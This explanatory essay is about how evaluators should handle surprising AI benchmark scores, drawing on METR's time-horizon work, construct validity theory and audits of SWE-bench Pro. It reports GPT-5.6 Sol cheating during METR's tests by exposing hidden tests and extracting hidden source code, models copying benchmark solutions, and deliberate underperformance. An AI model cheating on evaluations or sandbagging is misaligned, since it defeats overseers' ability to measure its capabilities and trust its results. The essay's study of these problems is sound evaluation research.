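METR (2026), a summary published in June, describes a much harder case. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model and then unreleased, on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. It found more cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

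The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the earlier example of 500 programming tasks, discarding shortcuts instead of counting them as failures changed the score by about 13 percentage points. Here the same choice changes the horizon by a factor of six, and counting the shortcuts as successes changes it by a factor of 24.

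The shape of the curve explains why. METR assumes that a model's chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*β* ln(*h*/*t*)))

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is a slope. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, a model that solves 36% of 30-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that solves 79% has a horizon of 270. But the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The verdicts on a few long tasks therefore determine how far the curve extends into a region with no data.

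Each treatment also has a bias. Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, though 11.3 hours would have attracted little attention. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR could have published it alone, since it came from the usual method and looked plausible.

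METR still had to decide whether the model was dangerous. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

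### Testing METR's reasoning

The trend implied a horizon of roughly 24 hours in June, one doubling above METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which was released in February (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The estimate of 11.3 hours is about one doubling below 24 hours, 71 hours is 1.6 doublings above it, and 270 hours is 3.5 above.

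Whether 270 hours should be treated as an error again depends on how uncertain the prediction is. If predictions from the trend have a standard deviation of one doubling, 270 hours is about as surprising as 85% was for the maths model. If the standard deviation is two doublings, 270 hours is 1.7 standard deviations from the prediction, which is too close to rule out from the trend alone.

The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A main author of METR's original paper regards the long-run slope as the important result and says he doesn't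 know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

But the slope of a trend can change, and comparing a score with the old trend is least useful for deciding whether it has. In November 2026, METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. If the finding is right, the long-term trend was already out of date for at least one developer when METR relied on it in June.

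Even so, METR's conclusion would hold under a much steeper trend. If horizons had doubled every two months instead of every four, 12 hours in February would have become 48 hours in June, still far below the highest estimate of 270 hours. The trend is therefore good evidence against that estimate but weak evidence against the estimate of 71 hours, particularly since the latter's interval starts at 13 hours.

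The benchmark scores are harder to assess, because METR doesn't name the benchmarks and the scores came from the model's developer, OpenAI. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but it's unclear which result it would have preferred, since a company may want its model to look both capable and safe. If GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on those benchmarks, its scores were too high, which would strengthen METR's conclusion that it was not far ahead. But a benchmark can't reveal a large lead if the best models already score close to 100% on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concluded that the model was below even the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is compatible with METR's conclusion but doesn't independently confirm it.

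Benchmarks may also agree with each other and still be a poor guide to real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on real tasks inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a task length of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, having adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. The projections were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. This gap limits what METR could infer from benchmarks, but it favours METR's main conclusion, because a model that does worse on real research than on tests is further from automating that research.

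Later evidence also supports METR. In November it updated its time horizons with a revised set of tasks. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, says recent models including GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, or 40 hours. It would be strange if the older model had managed 270 hours. The comparison is second-hand and the tasks are different, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether the right figure in June was 11 hours or 40.

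### Real jumps that look like errors

An evaluator can reject a surprising score that reflects a real improvement, or accept one that is an artefact. The first mistake is a serious risk because AI has sometimes improved far faster than a reasonable person would have predicted.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, is an extreme example. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, the news site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98%.) The odds of solving a problem had risen from about 1:19 to about 41:1, a nearly 800-fold increase in 14 months.

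The corrections explain only part of the jump. Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if the same share of Tier 4 was faulty, and the best model of 2025 had answered every faulty problem correctly without getting credit, its true score would have been at most 5 + 42 = 47%. The reported 97.6% also has a small inconsistency of the kind that the GRIM test detects, because 42 correct answers out of 43 is 97.7%. The reported figure would fit 41 out of 42, or someone may have truncated the score instead of rounding it. Neither possibility affects the size of the jump.

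Anyone who had used the 2025 score to set a range for late 2026 would almost certainly have flagged the new score. That would have been right, because a flag only means that the score needs an explanation. It would have been a mistake to treat the score's improbability as proof of an error.

Experts have made similar errors about the pace of progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR's estimate was about 2. In its original paper, METR measured one doubling every six to seven months and projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, models would reach that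 horizon in mid-2027 at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports.

Forecasts have been too high on some measures. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates the length of real tasks that models can do by a factor of more than 100. Evaluators predicting benchmark scores should therefore look at how past predictions of benchmark scores turned out, rather than at forecasts of AI progress in general.

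She can build this record into the calculation. If her past predictions were five points too low on average, she raises the expected score to 67%, for runs with and without an artefact, and keeps the standard deviation at 7. The probability that the 85% score contains an artefact then falls from 82% to 41%.

She can also allow for jumps explicitly. Suppose one model in ten differs from its prediction by much more than usual, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same as for artefacts. The probability of an artefact is then 48%. When large jumps are about as common and as varied as large faults, she can't tell them apart from the score alone and needs to investigate further.

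METR's treatment of Opus 4.6 is an example of such an investigation. Most of METR's tasks are private, but about 15% are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' horizons generally changed by 5 to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a small public set of AI research problems. On four of these problems, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0, 25, 25 and 50%, and Opus 4.6 had 100, 100, 86 and 100%.

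METR concluded that an Anthropic model's surprisingly high scores on RE-Bench tasks seemed legitimate, although they looked like contamination. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, which is weak evidence, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Stronger evidence than Anthropic's word is that the model also did unusually well on other tasks that involve optimising something, as the RE-Bench tasks do. A leak of the RE-Bench tasks would not produce those results. METR also concluded that a few tasks can have a large effect on a model's time horizon.

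A jump in a model's time horizon can be real but reflect a smaller improvement than it seems to. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A modest improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder.

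### Errors that look plausible

An artefact is easiest to miss when the score is close to what everyone expected. In the example with a deviation of 7 points, a score of exactly 62% lowers the probability of a serious artefact from 10% to about 4%, or one run in 27. A plausible score is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that a run was sound.

METR made an error of this kind in its analysis of time horizons. To find the horizon *h* and the slope *β* for each model, its software was supposed to choose the values that made the observed successes and failures most likely. Until March 2026, it maximised a slightly different quantity:

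10 × (log-likelihood) − *β*²

The second term is a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often add such penalties (regularisation) to stop a statistical model from fitting noise. Here the penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which had opposite effects on strong and weak AI models.

Suppose a strong model solves 80% of two-hour tasks, and there are few tasks long enough to show where its success rate falls to 50%. With a slope of 0.7, the fitted curve reaches 50% at 14.5 hours. If a penalty in the fit reduces the slope to 0.65 and the curve still passes through the same point at two hours, it reaches 50% at 16.9 hours, or 16% later. For a weak model, most of the data come from tasks longer than the 50% point, so a shallower curve moves that point towards shorter tasks.

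METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the correction on 3 March 2026. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the mistake had raised them by up to 25%. That is small compared with the uncertainty METR already reported. Lee gives the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and an error of 25% would be hard to notice in a figure that might be wrong by a factor of five.

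Comparing each model with its predecessor would not have revealed the error either, because the same software had inflated the predecessor's horizon. Reading transcripts would not have revealed it, because the fault came after the grading. A control run on the analysis could have found it. The evaluator would generate artificial results from a curve with a known horizon, say 12 hours, and check whether the software returns 12. If it returns 14 on average over many repetitions, the software has a fault.

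After the correction, METR looked for other choices that might affect recent horizons. Using different curves lowered them by up to 35%, and capping the length of every task at eight hours lowered them by 10 to 15%. Trying to remove the effect of noise in the human times suggested a reduction of 25 to 40% for Opus 4.6, though METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. These are alternatives, not known errors, and METR notes that reasonable choices generally stay within the published intervals. But most of them lower the horizons, a pattern that would be missed by checking only whether each new horizon fell inside its interval.

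### Investigating only unwelcome results

People tend to look for faults when they dislike a result and to stop looking when they like it. In *Blind analysis* (2015), MacCoun and Perlmutter write that physicists noticed new estimates of physical constants agreeing with published values more closely than the margins of error should have allowed. Researchers had searched harder for mistakes when their results disagreed with earlier ones, which biased the results even if every correction was justified.

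The same thing can happen with AI scores. Suppose a model's true score is 62%. In every ten runs, on average, eight are sound, one has a fault that lowers the score by 20 points, and one has a fault that raises it by 20. If the developer investigates only the low scores and fixes what it finds, the average published score is (9 × 62 + 82)/10 = 64%, which is two points too high, and one published score in ten is 20 points too high. If the developer had investigated nothing, the average would have been right, though the scores would have varied more. The regrading of CORE-Bench carried a similar risk.

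An evaluator who investigates every score outside the expected range, and none inside it, will gradually pull her published results towards her expectations. If she then uses those results to set the next range, it will be too narrow, and she will flag even more real improvements.

Preregistration helps if it covers more than the expected range of scores. Before the run, the evaluator can write down which checks she will apply to every score, how she will treat shortcuts, how many times she will rerun a failed evaluation, and what evidence would persuade her that a surprising score is real. She should apply the same checks to a random selection of unsurprising scores. METR's routine checks to some extent for both scores that are too low and scores that are too high. It looks for spurious failures on a small set of tasks before the main run, and afterwards it checks for cheating and for whether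 the model had enough tokens. METR also had a standard rule for cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which prevented it from choosing whichever treatment gave the most convenient time horizon but couldn't make the resulting number reliable.

Blind analysis goes further by hiding the result until the analyst has made these decisions. A program might add a secret random number to every overall score, or replace the models' names with letters and shuffle them. The analyst settles the exclusions and the grading rules, and only then sees the real scores or names. Physicists have used such methods for many years, and MacCoun and Perlmutter recommend them well beyond physics.

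Somebody has to see a score to know that it is surprising, but the check can still be blind if two people divide the work. The first compares the scores with their expected ranges and gives the second person five runs to check, only one of which was flagged. The second person examines all five in the same way, without knowing the models, their scores or which run was flagged. The blinding will be imperfect, because an experienced reader may recognise a model by its style, and anyone who reads enough transcripts can estimate the score. It still removes the strongest temptation, which is to keep looking for errors until an unwelcome score changes.

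### When a low score is the dangerous mistake

For most purposes, a score that is too high does about as much harm as one that is too low, but tests for dangerous capabilities are an exception. If a test understates a model's hacking ability, the developer may release the model without enough protection. If the test overstates it, the developer may delay the release or add safeguards the model didn't need, which is costly but usually reversible.

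Suppose that missing a dangerous capability would do 20 times as much harm as taking an unnecessary precaution. The precaution is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the capability is real exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. If the surprising 85% had come from a hacking test instead of a maths test, an 82% probability of an artefact would still leave an 18% probability that the score is sound, well above 5%. The evaluator should therefore treat the model as dangerous until she has found the fault, even though she thinks there probably is one.

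Reassuring scores therefore need the most scrutiny on these tests, and developers have the least reason to question them. A refusal, a broken tool or a short length limit can hide a capability. Models may also underperform deliberately, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions automated monitors that look for this.

METR counts every cheating attempt as a failure. This is a sensible way to avoid overstating what a model can do, but it can understate the model's abilities, which is the greater risk when the purpose is to detect danger. A model that cheats on a 20-hour task might have been able to complete it honestly. Finding and exploiting a hidden test suite also takes skill, which a safety evaluator would want to know about even though it earns no credit on the task. METR therefore had good reason to publish the higher estimates alongside the 11.3-hour one.

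### What to do with the score

The evaluator can accept the score, rerun the evaluation, correct the result, report a range, or withhold the score. The right choice depends on what she has found and who will use the number.

An evaluator should accept a surprising score once independent evidence supports it, and revise her expectations for the next model. If a maths model that surprised her with 85% then scores 83% on 200 newly written problems of the same difficulty, the 85% is probably real. She doesn't need to explain why the model improved so much. She should still publish the range she originally predicted, so that readers can see the score fell outside it and judge her predictions.

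Rerunning is useful when the cause may be chance or a temporary fault. METR tested whether six models could speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 at first seemed to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Verification matters especially when someone picks the best of many attempts, because the highest score tends to be partly luck. For the same reason, an evaluator who reruns a test should report every run or their average. If she stops as soon as a score falls within the range she expected, the score will match her expectation because of when she chose to stop.

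A rerun won't help with a fault that affects every run. If the evaluator knows the cause, she can correct the fault, as long as she applies the correction to all the models she compares. She should publish the old and new scores together with the reason for the change. METR's time-horizon page has a dated list of updates, and its separate note on the regularisation mistake gives the faulty formula and the size of the effect. Readers who used the earlier horizons can therefore work out how much to adjust them.

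When the evidence doesn't favour one treatment, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, and the range should reflect the unresolved question. The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how the result depends on the treatment of cheating, and their average would have no clear meaning. Two scores for one model can also describe two different systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, as 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% with a set-up that let it keep its reasoning between moves. As with the two harnesses discussed earlier, each score needs a description of its set-up.

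Withholding a score is a last resort, for when it would mislead readers even with an explanation. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate "that we can stand behind". It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using. Withholding protects readers from false precision, but if evaluators withhold surprising scores most often, the published record will look smoother than progress really was, and later evaluators will set their ranges for plausible scores too narrowly.

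An outside evaluator may not be free to make this choice alone. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's summary. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. If a developer blocked only unwelcome results, this would have the same effect as investigating only unwelcome results. An evaluator can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance to disclose that it tested the model, whether or not it publishes a score. A version of METR's page whose latest logged update was in May 2026 listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. METR gave limited capacity as one reason for such gaps, but readers couldn't tell whether it had never tested these three models or had tested them and doubted the results.

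## Checking the score and validating the benchmark

Some surprising scores turn out to have their cause in the benchmark itself. Repairing it is then a matter of instrument validation, which examines the benchmark rather than one model's score. An evaluator who only screens scores will miss some faults that validation would find, and the reverse is also true. The following table shows the possible combinations for the benchmark of 2,000 chemistry calculations, on which the model's developer reports 70%:

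| | Plausible score | Implausible score |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound benchmark** | The publisher claims only to measure skill at chemical calculations, and a careful run gives 69% | A short length limit cuts off many responses, and the model scores 41% |
| **Unsound benchmark** | The publisher claims to measure fitness for laboratory work, and a careful run gives 69% | A fifth of the answer key is wrong, and a model that has memorised the key scores 93% |

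An evaluator who screens the two scores of 69% will flag neither. Somebody has to look at actual laboratory work to find the problem with the claim about it. For example, chemists could rate several models' plans for real experiments, and the publisher could check whether the models with higher scores get better ratings.

Validation would not reveal the length limit, because the fault is in one evaluator's harness and the questions, answers and grading are fine. In the last case, either checking the score or validating the benchmark could expose the faulty key. A model that works out every answer correctly would score about 80%, so 93% is higher than correct answers alone can earn. Reviewers could also find the wrong answers in the key without testing any model, but they would not learn that this model had memorised them.

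### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence about the quality it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because many of the qualities they study have no definitive measure. They can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, but they have no similar standard for an anxiety test.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking a test of an unobserved quality, which they call a construct, against a network of expected relations. They call this system of laws a nomological network. The laws, which may be only statistical, connect constructs to each other and to things researchers can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network.

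In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. This fits a test of proneness to anxiety, but the test might measure academic ambition instead. Further studies find that the scores correlate with ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The first two correlations fit anxiety, and the very weak correlations with social class and career aims make ambition an unlikely explanation.

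Cronbach and Meehl add that researchers validate only "a principle for making inferences" from a test, not the test itself. The chemistry benchmark can therefore be valid for a claim about calculations but not for one about laboratory work.

When a prediction from the network fails, there are three possible explanations. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the researchers may have run the study badly. A surprising AI score leaves the same three suspects:

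| Cronbach and Meehl's suspect | Counterpart for an AI score | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The test | The benchmark does not measure the ability | Many models have odd results on the same items, whoever runs them |
| The theory | The expected score was wrong | The model also does better or worse than expected on newly written tests of the ability |
| The way the study was run | The run had a fault | The score changes when someone runs the same model on the same items with different software |

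For example, the maths model was expected to score 62% but scored 85%. The prediction assumed that the model's capability was about 155, that the benchmark measured much the same ability as the tests behind that estimate, and that the harness and grader worked. At least one of these assumptions was probably wrong, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Which suspect to doubt first

Cronbach and Meehl say the answer depends on how much other evidence supports each part. If a child has an IQ of 135 but three teachers complain that he is stupid, psychologists check the procedure for errors and, if they find none, believe the test. But they trust intelligence tests partly because early scores agreed with teachers' judgements. If the first tests had disagreed with teachers in this way, psychologists would have discarded them.

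Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that language-model benchmarks are closer to those first tests. He says that when theory and scores conflict, we should often doubt the benchmark first, because machine learning researchers have only begun to develop rigorous ways of validating their tests. He is discussing conflicts between whole abilities, such as when models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. For one surprising score, it usually makes sense to check the run first, since this takes less work. If 20 other models have scored about as expected on the benchmark, a fault that affects every model is also a less likely explanation.

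The psychologist Denny Borsboom does not accept that a network of correlations can establish validity. He holds that a test is valid only if the quality it measures exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben replies that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning in this sense, and that if such causes exist, they should produce the expected correlations anyway. Agreement with the network is then necessary for validity but not sufficient. Borsboom's objection has some force for AI benchmarks, whose scores can rise together because of leaked items or because newer models are better at almost everything.

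The correlations that make scores predictable are also part of the evidence for a benchmark's validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores for other abilities (discriminant validity).

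A benchmark can be excellent for screening and poor on the second criterion. Suppose scores on a test of "legal reasoning" follow general capability almost perfectly. An evaluator could predict a new model's score to within a point or two and would quickly notice a faulty run, but the test would add little information about legal reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about intelligence tests for children. Scores should rise with age, but an item that correlated at 0.95 with age would be suspect. Epoch AI's results suggest that this is a concern for AI benchmarks too, since correlations between benchmarks in different categories were only slightly lower than correlations within a category.

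### How common weak benchmarks are

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened these and kept 522. A team of 29 experts then went through the 522 and included 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The reviewers recorded how each article defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims:

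- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested. Only about 41% of all the articles therefore had a widely accepted definition.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar.
- 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity.

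The last figure is probably too high, because the evidence could be as little as a suggestion that the design captured what users want. The figures are also approximate. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

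Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a summary for general readers, that about half of the papers lack a clear definition. They presumably count some contested definitions as unclear, because only 21.8% of the papers have no definition at all.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller assessment, scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria and similarly found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results. The criteria also include publishing the scores of random guessing and of people. When a publisher omits these scores, every evaluator who wants to screen a result has to work them out separately.

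### METR's revised tasks

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. METR generally removed or updated tasks because they had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or shortcuts. Evaluators find the same faults when they investigate surprising scores, but METR does not say how many of these tasks it found that way.

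The revision changed some models' 50% time horizons a good deal:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. These figures are from before METR corrected its curve-fitting mistake in March.

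METR had also switched evaluation software, which might have caused some of the change. To check, it ran three models on the new tasks with both programs. The time horizons were nearly the same (116 and 119 minutes for o3), so most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, and they are more precise because the new set has more long tasks. But METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which it attributes to updating the set "without having a rigid selection criteria". Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

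### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first checked each task's instructions, tests and attempted solutions by models, and marked 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, software agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each task, which identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the estimate excludes any broken tasks that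 the filter missed.

The score of 80.3% deserved a flag in any case. It means the best model passed 587 tasks, but if 200 are broken, only 531 are sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution can pass. The agents found about 30 of these and the engineers about 69, too few to explain all the passes on broken tasks. On the others, the model may have chosen the details that the tests required by chance, or it may have seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

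Two later repairs of the same 731 tasks differed greatly in size. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* started with 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) audited every task and repaired or removed 480 (66%), leaving 642. It may have repaired many tasks that OpenAI would not have called broken, so the 66% does not contradict OpenAI's 30%. But a repair that starts with public reports will miss faults that nobody has a reason to report. In 75 of the 102 revised tasks, the tests were too narrow and could reject correct work. A developer whose model fails such a task has good reason to report it, but is less likely to report a test that wrongly passes its model.

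### How selective repairs confirm expectations

Suppose the owner of a 200-item benchmark expects a new model to score 80%. The model can solve 150 items, or 75%. The grader rejects ten of its correct answers and accepts ten of its wrong ones, so the errors cancel and the model scores 75%. The owner is disappointed, rereads the failures and corrects the grading of the ten rejected correct answers. The score rises to the expected 80%, so the owner stops looking and never finds the ten wrong answers that the grader accepted. Each repair was justified, but together they made the score less accurate.

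The circularity problem arises when an owner repairs a benchmark only where it gives surprising results. The benchmark gradually comes to agree with expectations, and that agreement then looks like evidence that both are right. This effect lasts longer than the effect of investigating only unwelcome scores, because the repaired items affect every model tested afterwards.

Medical statisticians call a similar practice discrepant resolution. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in which 220 patients take both a new diagnostic test and an older, imperfect one. The two tests agree for 211 patients, or 95.9%. A definitive test on the other nine supports the new test in eight cases. Some investigators would then correct the eight older results and report agreement for 219 of the 220 patients, or 99.5%.

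But for seven of the 211 patients, the two tests agree on the wrong result. Nobody rechecks those patients, so the errors are never found. The new test is actually right for 212 patients, or 96.4%. Rechecking only disagreements can never reduce the agreement, however poor the recheck is. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would increase it. With nine disagreements, a coin toss would give about 98% agreement on average.

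In a benchmark, the model's answers correspond to the new test and the answer key corresponds to the older one. If reviewers check only the answers marked wrong, they will miss any item where the model's answer and the key have the same error.

An audit that covers only failures cannot find solutions that the benchmark wrongly accepted, and there can be many of these. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to the 30 best submissions. The new tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

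Selecting questions by how well they fit the existing ranking has a similar effect. If a benchmark's owner deleted every question flagged by Truong and colleagues' statistics without reading any of them, the remaining questions would agree better with each other and with the old ranking, even if some of the deleted questions were sound. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency may lower a test's validity.

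### Why owners repair selectively anyway

Checking surprising items first is efficient. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image-recognition benchmarks, found that between 42% and 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models on ImageNet-Hard were on images the audit flagged as mislabelled.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) argues for checking labels selectively to reduce cost. The benchmark has 4,917 items that ask which meaning a word has in a sentence, and most of the labels are uncontroversial. To avoid paying people to check every label, the researchers had a panel of models rank the items by how strongly their predictions contradicted the labels, then sent only the most suspicious items to human reviewers. On the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost five.

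The researchers take this as evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised the old labels would have done worse after the change. This is a good argument for those 211 items, but the size of the gain, almost four percentage points on the whole benchmark, is partly a result of how they were selected. The panel chose items on which models disagreed with the labels, so changes were likely to favour models. Memorised mistakes are most likely among the items the panel did not send for review.

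Using models to choose or review items also introduces the models' own blind spots. On ImageNet-A, another set of difficult images, the two automated judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed almost all the errors an annotator found.

### Safeguards and their costs

An owner can reduce the circularity by fixing the repair rules before seeing which models benefit. The rules might define a fault as a test that requires something the instructions omit, and specify who decides, what they may see and when changes take effect. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a benchmark on the characteristics of speakers, used some of these precautions. It selected items for relabelling partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels, and later tested Claude on the result. The main annotators therefore did not see the model's answers, people following written guidelines decided the final labels, and the paper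 tested several other models as well. It still advises caution about Claude's scores.

Strict rules can't cover every kind of fault, because nobody can foresee them all. An owner who discovers a new kind must either leave faulty items in place until the next version or make an exception, which brings back some of the discretion the rules were meant to remove. Cronbach and Meehl add the more demanding requirement that researchers validate the test again with fresh data after any change in scoring, because the results that prompted a repair can't also serve as evidence that it worked.

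Reviewing unsurprising items is the most direct remedy. The FDA says that investigators who want unbiased estimates must use a definitive test to recheck at least some of the cases on which the two tests agree. In their study of answer keys, Land and Bikel checked both flagged and unflagged items and found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

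The 3% fault rate among unflagged items matters because they usually far outnumber flagged ones. If a benchmark has 2,000 items and 100 are flagged, these rates imply 81 faulty items among the flagged and 57 among the unflagged. An owner who reviewed only the flagged items would miss about 40% of the faults. Finding the other 57 would mean reading 1,900 items, or about 33 for each fault. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged items is a reasonable compromise. If reviewers find three faulty items in a sample of 100, the owner can report that about 3% of the unflagged items are probably faulty, with a plausible range of about 1 to 9%.

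Automated review makes it easier to cover every item. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used a language model to compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything. This check did not depend on whether any model had passed, and 161 tasks remained flagged after a human review. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also ran four combinations of model and scaffold on all 731 tasks, at least 2,924 runs, and had a language model examine the failures. This added only 39 tasks to the list.

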